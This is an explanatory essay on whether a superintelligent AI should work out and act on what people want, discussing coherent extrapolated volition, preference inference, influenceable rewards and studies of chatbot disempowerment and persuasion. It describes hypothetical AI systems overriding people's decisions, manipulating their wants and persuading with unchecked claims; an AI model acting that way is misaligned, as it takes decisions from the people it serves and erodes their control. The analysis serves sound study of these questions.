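# Should a superintelligent AI determine what people want? The argument from human sovereignty and free will

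## The proposal and the refusal in outline

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, including predicting what people would choose. Some people propose that such a system should work out what humanity wants, or would want if wiser, and then act on the result. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, sets out the best-known of these proposals, usually shortened to CEV. Under CEV, a superintelligence would act on the wishes people would share if they knew more and had thought longer.

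Those who reject the whole family of proposals hold that people should keep final authority over their own wants, even against a superintelligence that knows those wants better than they do. This goes further than ordinary distrust of machines, and it is slightly odd, because people routinely defer to someone who knows better, such as a doctor about a rash or a mechanic about an engine noise. Those who refuse think that knowing better counts for less than usual when the subject is a person's own wants.

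### Why let a machine work out what people want?

The simplest way to use a powerful AI is to give it orders, but an order conveys only a small part of what the speaker wants. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article from a wiki on making AI systems pursue what people intend, gives the example of someone who asks for orange juice when the juice in the refrigerator is poisonous. A system that followed only the words of the request would pour it, though a friend who knew about the poison would not, and the damage from such obedience grows with the system's power. Drawing on the old story of the genie, Yudkowsky writes that whoever finds a bottle with three wishes in it should probably lock it away unless the genie attends to more than the wording. He is equally critical of a genie that explains why a wish is dangerous and then grants it because the owner indignantly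 insists, since he sees little moral difference between killing a man that way and shooting him.

Even a clear order can rest on a mistake. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants a diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. The diamond is in box B. A helper who knows this and gives him box A has done what he asked but has not helped him. Fred is wrong about a small fact, but people make larger mistakes about careers, marriages and wars, where nobody can find the right answer just by looking.

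A programmer might try to avoid both problems by writing down what is good for people and having the AI pursue the list. Yudkowsky argues that a system that can rewrite itself and pursues one fixed goal will block attempts to change that goal, so an error in the list could outlast the people who made it. He expects errors because he puts the number of separate drives in human psychology in the hundreds, and ten principles would leave out nearly all of them. One result he imagines is an AI that sacrifices people's liberty to keep them from harm. A longer list is better but does not solve the problem. Arbital cites the philosopher William Frankena, whose catalogue of things good in themselves includes life, health, pleasure, happiness and 25 other entries, and is still incomplete. The same article suggests that ancient Greeks programming a superintelligence would have asked for glorious deaths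 in battle. Today's programmers cannot be sure that their own list would look any better to their descendants.

A system that finds out what people want is therefore attractive. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a later report that shares Yudkowsky's title, presents a choice between programming in a particular ethical theory and building a system to discover what goals people would want on reflection. Many critics share Yudkowsky's motive. He wants to stop programmers from imposing their own morality on everybody else, and one of his stated aims is to keep humankind in charge of its own destiny. The refusal amounts to the charge that having an AI determine what people want would defeat that aim.

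### Decision, preference and volition

"What someone wants" is ambiguous, and much of the disagreement depends on which meaning is used. Suppose Nadia is moving to a new city and has seen three flats. She signs the lease on the one by the river because the agent is standing over her with a pen and she is too embarrassed to ask for another day. If anyone had asked her to rank the three, she would have put the one on the hill first. She does not know that the hill flat is above a bar that plays music until three in the morning, or that the river flat floods. Nadia sleeps lightly and owns many books. If she had known, she would have taken the third flat, which looks onto a courtyard and which she barely glanced at.

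A *decision* is what a person actually chooses or says, here and now, and Nadia's is the river flat. A *preference* is a person's ranking of the options, whether or not she has stated it or acted on it, and Nadia ranks the hill flat first. A *volition*, in Yudkowsky's sense, is what a person would choose with the relevant knowledge and reflection, and Nadia's is the courtyard flat. Because these are three different flats, a helper who sets out to give Nadia what she wants has to pick one of them.

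Some theories tie preference more closely to decision than everyday speech does. In a post to SL4, a mailing list on superintelligence, Yudkowsky pointed out that the original mathematics of expected utility, the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, derives wants from decisions. If a person's decisions meet certain consistency conditions, a mathematician can summarise them as the pursuit of a single scale of value, and that scale is all that "wanting" means in the theory. On this reading, Nadia's signature shows that she preferred the river flat to an awkward scene followed by the hill flat. That may describe her afternoon fairly, but it is a poor guide to where she would like to live. An AI that inferred her wants directly from her behaviour would need some way to distinguish her preference in that situation from her preference about where to live.

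An AI would have to do three things to get from signatures like Nadia's to an action on behalf of a whole population. It would have to *infer* what people want now from what they say and do, *extrapolate* what they would want after specified improvements, such as more knowledge or more time to think, and *combine* the wants of many people into one answer it can act on. CEV requires all three, whereas a website that guesses which flats Nadia would like to see only has to infer.

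### Sovereignty, autonomy and free will

Public arguments about what people would lose by handing decisions to superintelligent AI tend to use several terms as if they meant the same thing. During the dispute of November 2026 over this proposal, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, moved between "agency", "control", "decision-making power" and "free will" without defining any of them. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, wrote of "self-determination", while Marshall (2026) used "sovereignty" in his title, *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*. This loose usage causes some confusion. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi complained of the slide from ceding "some decision-making power" to forfeiting free will, since anyone who lets an AI write code has already ceded some decision-making power.

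*Personal sovereignty* is a person's right to make their own choices, even if someone else would choose better. The choice of flat is Nadia's, even if her sister is a surveyor who knows more about buildings.

*Autonomy* is the capacity to govern one's life by motives one recognises as one's own. It comes in degrees, and a person can lose it while keeping the right to decide. A patient under anaesthetic cannot govern anything, but a surgeon who removes a mole she had asked him to leave alone still violates that right.

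*Free will* is the kind of control over one's choices that makes them one's own doing. Philosophers dispute what that control requires, especially whether a person can have it if earlier causes settle everything she does. Having control over a choice does not give a person the right to make it. A bank clerk who gives a customer's savings to charity may act with as much free will as anyone, but he has no right to give the money away.

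Suppose an AI cancels Nadia's lease on the river flat and signs her up for the courtyard one. This overrides her sovereignty but does not obviously reduce her autonomy, because she can reason about flats as well as she could the day before, and the cancellation does not make her original choice to sign the river lease any less free. If the AI had instead used false urgency to pressure her into asking for the courtyard flat herself, she would have formally made the decision, but her autonomy would have suffered. An objection based only on "free will" does not distinguish between these two harms.

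### The refusal in four claims

Put carefully, the refusal runs as follows.

1. Suppose that a superintelligence predicts better than a person what that person would choose on reflection.
2. Knowing someone's wants better does not give authority over that person.
3. Acting on inferred wants, without or against the person's actual decision, exercises that authority.
4. So acting in this way wrongs people even when the answer is right.

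"Right" in the last claim means only that the AI has correctly identified what the person would choose on reflection, as it has in Nadia's case. She moves into the courtyard flat, sleeps well, and says a year later that she would have picked it herself had she known. Those who accept the four claims reply that the AI still wronged her, and that her contentment, though welcome, does not show otherwise.

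Yudkowsky, who proposed CEV, supports claim 2. He writes that a CEV "has no moral authority", and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match one. He sees it as something people built, useful in an emergency, which should help without arguing or giving orders. If he is right, his disagreement with the refusal is mostly about claim 3. A system that gives no orders can still remake the conditions under which everybody lives, and denying that it has authority does not settle whether this counts as exercising authority or only as helping on a very large scale.

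The example of Fred and his boxes helps show what claim 3 covers. Yudkowsky lists what a helper who knows where the diamond is might do: advise Fred to ask for box B, open both boxes and let him look, hand him box B, destroy box A with a flamethrower, quietly move the diamond into box A, or leave him to learn from his mistake. Advising Fred and opening the boxes leave the decision with him, and the refusal allows both. Handing him box B replaces his choice with the helper's. Moving the diamond is harder to classify, because Fred gets the box he picked and the diamond he wanted, but someone has arranged his affairs without his knowledge.

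Taken literally, claim 3 would make even that wrong, along with a good deal of ordinary kindness. Arbital describes a friend who asks for orange juice and receives lemonade because there is no orange juice left. Nobody consulted him about the lemonade, but he has no complaint, probably because he can hand it back. Claim 3 is more plausible if it covers only acts that people cannot easily turn down, on matters that are theirs to decide. The restricted claim still covers the cases at issue, because someone who dislikes what a superintelligence has done to the world can hardly turn it down.

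The fourth claim also does not follow from the first three alone. Claim 2 rules out one source of authority, but the AI might have authority from another. Nadia might have told the system in advance to overrule her if she was about to sign something foolish, the case might be an emergency, or the person might be a small child. The argument therefore needs two more premises, that no such source is present and that exercising authority one lacks wrongs the person subjected to it. Most people will readily grant the second. The first has to be shown case by case, and a defender of CEV has every reason to challenge it.

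### Refusing from right and refusing from error

Claim 1 is a concession that there is a fact about what each person would choose on reflection, and that a machine could find it more reliably than the person could. Whether there is such a fact is itself open to doubt. The easy objection to any proposal of this kind is that the machine might be wrong, and people who rely on it don't have to say whether a machine that was right would be entitled to act. The concession removes this objection, so any that remain must concern the right to decide.

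Many people object only that an AI may be wrong about what people want, and so should not act on its conclusions. That is a respectable position, but it is separate from the refusal based on sovereignty and free will, and weaker. Yudkowsky defends a similar rule between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his answer and not claim to be serving some deeper wish of his. But Yudkowsky's reasons concern the friends. People extrapolate one another's wishes unreliably, and evolution has left them too fond of meddling in other lives "for their own good". The rule would not apply to a judge without those faults, and Yudkowsky acknowledges this when he says that different precautions apply to genies.

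If someone refuses the proposal only because the machine makes mistakes, the same reasoning starts to favour the machine once it makes fewer mistakes than the person. Mills reports an argument of this form from people who favour deferring to AI. They argue that when the statistics show autonomous cars are safer than human drivers, the logical course is for humans to drive far less. Someone who objected to the cars only because of their accident rate would then have no objection left.

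The weaker refusal may last longer than this suggests. For a person to drop it, the machine has to be more reliable than she is, and she has to recognize this using only her own inferior judgment. Checking a claim about what she would want after fifty years of reflection is much harder than counting car crashes. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this constraint in a safety rule for builders, that they should trust nothing until they see that it works better than they do. Nobody has yet built the machine that claim 1 supposes, so for now the refusal from error leads to the same conclusion as the refusal from right, with fewer premises.

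The same person can make both the refusal from error and the refusal from right. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reprints a post in which Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, discusses the old claim that autocrats decide better than democracies. "Even if this were true (which I doubt!)", he writes, no society should give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security, and he applies the point to government by AI. The doubt in parentheses is a refusal from error, and the rest of the sentence is a refusal from right. But he was writing about government, where one decision binds millions of people who disagree. Because Nadia's lease binds her rather than a whole society, the case for leaving it to her has to rest on something other than democracy.

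## Inferring what people want from what they do and say

Before an AI could decide whether to overrule Nadia about her lease, it would have to estimate what she wants, and its only evidence would be what she does and says. Researchers call this kind of estimation inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward that scores how good each outcome is, and a system learns behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from observed behaviour.

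### The noisy-choice model

The simplest way to work back is to assume that people always pick what they value most. A single slip then ruins the inference, because anyone who once orders tea by mistake must prefer tea. The standard repair is to assume that people choose noisily, and that they make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. As a formula:

P(a) ∝ exp(βU(a))

Here *a* is one of the available options, P(a) is the probability that the person picks it, and U(a) is its numerical value to her. β (beta) measures how closely her choices follow these values. The exponential function, exp, turns a difference in value into a ratio of probabilities, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing exp(βU(a)) for each option by the sum over all options gives the probabilities.

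Suppose coffee is worth 2 to Nadia, tea is worth 1, and β is 1. Then exp(2) is about 7.39 and exp(1) is about 2.72, so she orders coffee with probability 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73 mornings in 100. With β at 3 she would order coffee on about 95 of those mornings, and with β at 0 on about 50.

An observer can work backwards from Nadia's choices by dividing the probability of coffee by the probability of tea and taking the logarithm, which gives β × (U(coffee) − U(tea)). From 73 coffees and 27 teas, the observer can estimate that this product is about 1, but cannot estimate β and the utility gap separately. Nadia may have a mild preference and choose fairly carefully (a gap of 1 and a β of 1), or she may love coffee and order half asleep (a gap of 10 and a β of 0.1). The prediction for tomorrow is the same either way, but the difference matters to anyone weighing Nadia's desire for coffee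 against what somebody else wants.

The model also handles habitual mistakes badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people make systematic mistakes as well as random ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. Nadia habitually signs whatever a waiting agent puts in front of her. If she has rented five flats this way, the noisy-choice model treats the repetition as strong evidence that she liked all five, because it assumes mistakes are random.

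### Separating wants from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the obvious remedy, inferring a person's errors along with her wants, cannot work from behaviour alone. They divide a person into a *reward* R, which scores every action in every situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those scores into conduct, biases and bad habits included. Her *policy* π is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. The observer knows π and is trying to find R.

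Many different pairs of planner and reward produce the same π. In the noisy-choice formula, for example, reversing the signs of both β and U leaves every probability unchanged. For simplicity, suppose Nadia now orders coffee every morning. Here are three explanations.

| How she chooses (planner) | What she wants (reward) | What she orders | What a helper should bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the option with the highest score | Coffee 1, tea 0 | Coffee | Coffee |
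| Takes the option with the lowest score | Coffee −1, tea 0 | Coffee | Tea |
| Orders coffee out of habit, whatever the scores | Coffee 0, tea 0 | Coffee | Either, since she wants nothing |

All three predict the same order every morning for the rest of her life, so no amount of watching will tell them apart. The observer cannot rule out any reward at all, because for each one there is a possible planner that ignores it and still produces Nadia's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that whatever an AI does in this state of ignorance, its shortfall under some reward it cannot rule out will be at least half of the worst possible.

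Scientists often face a similar problem. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of data points, and scientists usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann check whether preferring simplicity would work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any pair that yields Nadia's behaviour needs a program at least about as long as the shortest one for the behaviour itself, because adding one instruction, "apply the planner to the reward", turns a program for the pair into a program for the behaviour. The explanations in the table come very close to that minimum. The habit explanation, for instance, is just the behaviour plus a column of zeros.

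A realistic account of Nadia would be longer than the silly ones, because it would have to specify how far embarrassment outweighs her own ranking of flats and why an irrelevant number sways her more over chocolate than over wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the silly accounts. It also can't distinguish the realistic account from one in which Nadia wants exactly the opposite and consistently acts against her wants, because the two programs differ by little more than a couple of minus signs.

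Some parts of this argument are more secure than others. The mirror image is a problem in any programming language that can express a minus sign in little code. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the realistic account must be long, and they support this with evidence that people disagree about what counts as an error. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice was rational after someone argues with them. People have looked for a simple theory of human error for several thousand years, and one may yet turn up, but the mirror image would still be a problem.

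Yet people constantly infer what others want, and they often agree. Nadia's sister would see at once that Nadia signed out of embarrassment. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation and that go beyond a preference for simplicity. These *normative assumptions* are beliefs about which wants are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. The designers of an AI that infers wants have to give it similar assumptions.

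If the designers count giving in to a pushy agent as an error, Nadia wanted the hill flat. If they count avoiding awkward scenes as one of her wants, she got what she wanted. Both readings fit everything she will ever do. Yudkowsky hoped to stop programmers from imposing their own morality on everybody else, but some imposition is unavoidable at the first step. It can be small, because an assumption about how to interpret people's behaviour commits the programmers to much less than a list of what is good for people would.

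### Would a smarter observer do better?

The proof makes it unlikely that a superintelligence could overcome this problem where present algorithms fail. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so it can already predict everything she does and would learn nothing more by watching her. Greater intelligence could help only by improving those predictions, which are already perfect.

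Asking Nadia does not solve the problem by itself, because speech is also behaviour. A woman who loved the river flat and got everything backwards would also say "I wish I had waited a day". To take the remark as regret, an observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say. That assumption is very reasonable, but it is still normative. Designs in which the AI stays unsure of the goal and keeps asking also need a normative assumption.

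Looking inside the head is more promising. In an example of Armstrong and Mindermann's, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money, or she may want Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win. If she wants the money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls because it is above one half. If she wants Bob, she estimates it from his confident manner and calls because it is below one half. Anyone who could read these steps would know which she wanted, provided they had correctly identified the quantity in her brain that represented her chance of winning. Nothing in a brain is labelled, so they would have to work out what its parts stand for. A superintelligence might well be better at this than human scientists, so extra intelligence could help here.

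A system that predicts all human behaviour can also predict how people would judge one another's mistakes. It could interpret Nadia's behaviour as her sister does, or as Nadia herself would after a night's sleep. The designers would then need to give it only one instruction, to interpret people as they interpret each other. This answers much of the practical worry, but the instruction is still an assumption that the data don't require, and it doesn't settle whose interpretation counts when people disagree. Even people's judgements of their own values change with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

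None of this refutes the first claim of the refusal, that a superintelligence predicts better than a person what she would choose on reflection. That claim is about a choice Nadia would make in certain circumstances, and the perfect observer can predict choices. Someone who defines Nadia's wants as that choice can avoid the puzzle about planners and rewards, but must then say which circumstances count as reflection.

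### Wants that move when an AI measures them

So far Nadia's wants have stayed the same while the AI studied them. In practice, a system that acts on people's wants also affects those wants. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a mild case, in which a system shows people manipulative advertisements, watches them buy the product, and records that they like it.

They also show that a system could have a reason to override people even if it had identified the right reward. If Nadia is less than perfectly rational, her choices earn less under R than the best possible choices would, so a system that could replace her decision-making with something better would score higher by doing so. They concede in a footnote that their formalism does not yet capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination", which are more or less what those who refuse want to protect.

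A perfectly rational Nadia would not be entirely safe either, if the system assigned a small probability to a desire it had installed being truly hers. Suppose her real wants are hard to satisfy, so the best she can do is worth 1. The system could install a craving that it can satisfy completely. The result is worth 100 if the craving is really hers, and 0.9 by her old standards if it is not. If the system puts the probability that the craving is hers at 2 per cent, installing it has an expected value of 0.02 × 100 + 0.98 × 0.9, or about 2.9, compared with 1 for leaving her alone.

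*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) gives each person a separate reward function for every state of mind he might be in, rather than one fixed function, and allows the AI's actions to move him from one state to another. The designer then has to choose which state's reward function to use to evaluate those actions.

The main example in Carroll and colleagues' paper is Bob, whose AI can show him conspiracy theories. At first, Bob would score seeing one at −100, but it would turn him into a believer who scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, three conspiracy theories total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so a system that looks more than two steps ahead does best by converting him and continuing to show him more. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks come close to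 this rule, because each click comes from the person as he is when he clicks.

Judging everything by Bob's initial state of mind protects him if he starts out as a sceptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the system feeds him conspiracy theories indefinitely, which the authors call lock-in. A therapy chatbot built this way could go on encouraging whatever unhealthy habits of thought a client had when it learned his preferences, even if he would have come to question them.

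Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules of this kind. Each one either permits influence that seems objectionable or is so cautious that the best action is often to do nothing. Some cases would be hard for anyone to judge, such as that of Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek longs to be a poet but never gets started. His AI could motivate him, but once he was living as a poet, he would dislike the life.

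We can't tell from the numbers alone whether Bob's AI has wronged him. If the example involved early-morning swimming instead of conspiracy theories, and Bob hated the first session but later wouldn't miss one, the numbers would be the same, and many people would thank the AI. Here too the designers must make a judgement that isn't in the data. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage, without any general theory, to help friends whose wants are changing.

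Their work also bears on Nadia's contentment a year after the AI moved her. Those who accept the refusal already held that she could be content and still have been wronged. Even someone who rejects the refusal has reason to be wary of her contentment, because the AI may have produced it. Her later approval is good evidence about the courtyard flat only if the AI did not change her standards in the meantime.

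### Losing options without noticing

In *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, Mitelut and colleagues argue that an AI's influence could narrow people's lives even if the AI were truthful, sought no power and understood their values perfectly. They use "agency" to mean people's actual control over the world, which someone could lose while still feeling in control.

They illustrate this with a simulation. An artificial person repeatedly picks one of four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run, while the value of each action drifts at random. At each step, a simulated AI works out the best action, suggests it, and slightly raises that action's value. In one version, this push is a two-hundredth as strong as the random drift. Over 10,000 steps, the person's choices narrowed to a single action. Total reward was much higher than without the AI, so measuring satisfaction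 would not have revealed a problem. The results were similar when the AI's knowledge of the person's values was fixed at the original values.

The authors call these simulations relatively trivial. The artificial person has no preference for variety, and nothing counteracts the loss of options. The result shows that small, well-meant nudges can add up to a large loss, but not how likely this would be among real people or how fast it would happen.

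A reader of the authors' online summary objected that wanting several good options is a typical human value, so an AI that had learned human values would preserve them. The objection is fair, and it also answers the point about self-determination, since the reward could include that too. One of the authors replied that human values are flexible, and that an optimiser will replace some of them with others that are easier to satisfy. The wish to decide for oneself could be among the first it replaces. The authors therefore want AI systems to compute the preservation of agency separately from reward, so that no gain in satisfaction can offset a loss of agency. That requirement would be another assumption supplied by designers, and an unusually strong one.

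Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, describes a related danger, that people who hand their decisions to an AI that serves their interests can gradually lose the skill of making them. Handing over decisions would also leave an AI that infers wants from choices with fewer choices to learn from. Once Nadia has stopped choosing flats, the AI can learn more about her taste in flats only from her reactions to the ones it chose.

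### Measurements of current systems

Researchers cannot yet test a superintelligence, but they have begun to measure how chatbots affect the hundreds of millions of people who use them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Both lead authors were at Anthropic when the study came out. The researchers looked for conversations that could distort the user's beliefs about reality, and for ones in which the user let the AI make moral judgements or do things that ought to express the user's own values, such as writing a breakup message. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations and a stronger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the stronger model's grades fell within one level of a human's.

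Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common when the subject was personal. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development. The researchers found signs of actual harm in a smaller number of conversations. Some users had sent messages that the AI drafted and came back to complain that "it wasn't me".

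The most troubling result for a system that infers what people want is that users gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. This came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share was also above average when users had visibly adopted false beliefs. People who do not notice that their beliefs have changed have no reason to complain. The share was below average when the transcript showed that someone had acted or judged against their own values, probably because users often express regret in such conversations.

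Developers use ratings like these to train preference models, which infer what people want from their behaviour. These models predict which responses people will like, and their predictions guide the chatbot's training. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over the user's judgement. They generated 32 responses to each prompt and examined which ones the preference model favoured. Selecting responses by the model's scores did not much change how often they took over the user's judgement. A model that had learned what people approve of therefore gave users little protection against losing their own judgement to the chatbot.

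The study covers one company's product and examines each conversation in isolation. It mostly measures potential harm because transcripts rarely reveal a user's real values. In the rated sample, problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study cannot establish whether the models or the users changed. It also acknowledges that the high approval might reflect a lasting human wish to defer, which would be a genuine want and not a distortion. None of these rates can be projected onto a superintelligence, but approval would still be weak evidence of what people want, since a more capable system trained to win approval would presumably be better at winning it.

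HumanAgencyBench, a benchmark Sturgeon and colleagues released in 2025, tests how often an assistant's behaviour supports human agency. Sharma and colleagues note that what happens to users also depends on how they treat the assistant, so even a perfect score would not show that users were keeping their own judgement.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured an AI's influence when it was asked to persuade people, unlike the chatbot influence discussed so far, which nobody had asked for. In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, participants chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, without being told which. In three of the experiments, they discussed a British policy question and rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after.

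The AI beat every group of human persuaders: ordinary people by 8.2 points, professional canvassers by 5.9, and elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6. Coaching from the same AI narrowed the debaters' gap to 4.1 points. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by about 7.

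The AI's advantage seems to have come from the number of claims it made. Without restrictions, it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Whether the claims were true made little difference, and participants mostly couldn't tell which ones were. Presenting facts is ordinary persuasion, but making many claims that work equally well when some are false is harder to distinguish from manipulation.

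If chatbots well short of superintelligence can already out-argue world champions, it would be rash to assume that a superintelligence could not. It is less clear how much more persuasive a superintelligence could be. An advantage that depends on volume may reach a limit when readers can take in no more. The experiments also tested only short conversations between strangers, most of them about policy, and nobody talked for years with a system that knew them intimately. The study shows what AI can do when instructed to persuade. A system built only to find out what people want would have no such instruction, although Bob's case shows how it could acquire an incentive to persuade.

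In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the participants, in most cases about ten months after their policy conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. An estimate of what people want can therefore depend heavily on when they are asked, even if they answer sincerely each time. To choose between the answers, a system needs some view about which version of a person should speak for her. Under CEV, that is a version who knows more and has thought for longer.

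## Extrapolating what people would want if they knew more

People often judge what someone wants by what she would want if she knew more. If Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, a friend who knows the diamond is in box B will say that Fred "really wants" box B. Yudkowsky begins with this example because the Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the Fred who is asking that hardly anyone notices one being substituted for the other.

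He describes in four ways what goes wrong if Fred gets the box he named. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would look back and wish he had chosen the other one. He wanted the box with the diamond all along, and was only guessing when he said "A." If he had known the facts, he would have chosen B.

With two boxes, all four descriptions are true, so a helper can rely on any of them. But some can be true when others are false. An AI could prevent the disappointment and the regret by giving Fred box A and making him fond of empty boxes, but he would still have wanted the diamond all along. That description is about Fred as he is now, while the others are about a later or imaginary Fred. Much of the dispute over extrapolation is about how far a helper can depart from the present Fred and still claim to be serving him.

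Yudkowsky then takes the extrapolation much further. He makes Fred a hunter-gatherer and asks what Fred would want the code of a safe superintelligence to look like. Fred has never heard of AI, so he would need years of teaching and would have to answer moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Chance events during those years would lead to different Freds who wrote different code, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. Even so, some of his present wishes are relevant. He may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that turned the solar system into paperclips.

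Yudkowsky uses the word *dynamic* for any procedure that takes knowledge of Fred's mind and produces an answer on his behalf. He warns that a procedure called "volition-extrapolating" may not actually extrapolate volition. Someone could give that name to a procedure that imagines a potted plant in Fred's place and decodes the waving of its leaves.

### Knowing more, thinking faster, being better

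Under CEV, the AI would improve its model of Fred in several ways before consulting it. If Fred *knew more*, he would ask for box B. If he *thought faster*, he would in effect have more time to think. In Yudkowsky's example, someone plans to get a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but with another week's thought would see how to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear. Yudkowsky extends "thought faster" to include thinking more intelligently. In both examples, the person keeps the same goal and gets better at reaching it.

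Under the clause *were more the people we wished we were*, extrapolation can change a person's goal. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve hurts people and must be stopped. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will deepen over the years, even after Fred learns that celestial beings are a myth. If Fred had less hatred, his plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to do it.

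Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a companion to the wiki's article on CEV, restates the improvements as more knowledge, more arguments considered and better self-understanding. Its example of self-understanding is a woman who campaigns to outlaw green shoes and believes she does so out of kindness. If she could read a printout of her emotions, she would see how bitter she is towards people who wear green shoes, and she would change her mind. The article acknowledges that self-control is harder to specify than knowledge, because someone has to say which parts of a person should control the others.

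The answer in the case of Steve's murder seems obvious only because readers side with the part of Fred that condemns hatred. If Fred hated nobody and was merely squeamish, and the Islets admired men who avenge insults, he might wish he were harder. The person he wished to be would kill Steve without remorse. Yudkowsky can reply that this wish would fade as Fred learned more, whereas the wish to be free of hatred would grow. That may be true, but it is a prediction about human psychology, and he admits he is not sure extrapolation brings out the best in people.

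As a safeguard, he would have the AI ask Fred which desires he wants counted before working out what they imply. A repressed wish to kill would then not count merely because it is strong. But if Fred were squeamish and ashamed of it, he would ask the AI to leave out his squeamishness instead.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far an AI can trust an extrapolation, and calls them ad hoc. *Spread* is unpredictability. If Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, and the AI can't predict his choice any more precisely, his volition about bananas has spread. *Muddle* is self-contradiction. Fred is muddled if he would not want a banana once he had one, but would complain indignantly if he didn't get one. He is also muddled if he refuses to discuss the possibility that box A is empty, and would be bewildered to find it empty.

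*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolation to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were.

| Distance | How the present person would react | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | It is his actual decision | Fred asks for box A |
| Short | He would readily agree once someone explained | Fred would want box B |
| Medium | He would need long education and argument, and would then find it obvious | Fred would not want Steve dead |
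| Long | He would find it incomprehensible | Fred's remote descendant-self has an unaccountable passion for cheesecake |

Yudkowsky argues that people's distant future selves should be better able to forbid than to command. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's unimaginably distant future selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thinks this would not justify encouraging people today to fill their lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have. As distance and spread grow, commands should lose force much faster than prohibitions. If the whole extrapolation becomes too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

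This caution is sensible, and resembles how people treat a friend who shouts a warning and has no time to explain. But an AI that can forbid enough options can also steer people. If it blocked Nadia's lease on the river flat and then on the hill flat, she would end up in the courtyard flat without being told to choose it. Yudkowsky partly anticipates this. He would require little agreement for the AI to rule out a narrow range of futures, but much more for it to steer people into such a range. Vetoes that left Nadia with only one flat ought to count as steering.

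A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky demoted the rule after two more days of thought, and he left the change of mind in the published text. He came to see his rules about influence as features of a pleasant world that a finished system might adopt, not as a fixed part of the system that programmers would switch on. He worried that too much built-in caution would make the programmers' first attempt hard to replace with something better. Giving "don't" more weight than "do" is therefore mostly something he hopes improved people would choose.

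### When Fred still disagrees

Under Yudkowsky's rule for friends, Fred's considered disagreement settles the matter, so a friend may extrapolate Fred's wishes only as far as Fred would readily agree. Yudkowsky notes that society makes dangerous exceptions, such as for parents with children.

Yudkowsky lifts the limit for an AI because of the genie that warns Fred and then grants his deadly wish. The example is persuasive against unconditional obedience, but it leaves out the option of refusing. By refusing, the genie would neither kill Fred nor replace his wish with a different one. The example therefore gives a powerful helper a reason to decline some requests, but not to carry out the wish that a wiser Fred would have made. To justify that, Yudkowsky adds the premise that humanity needs emergency first aid and that standing aside would be fatal.

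At short distance, Fred would agree if someone explained, so a helper who has a minute can explain and let him ask for box B. Overruling him gains something only when there is no time to explain, when he refuses to listen, or when he couldn't understand the explanation. In that last case, he is also least able to notice if the helper is wrong.

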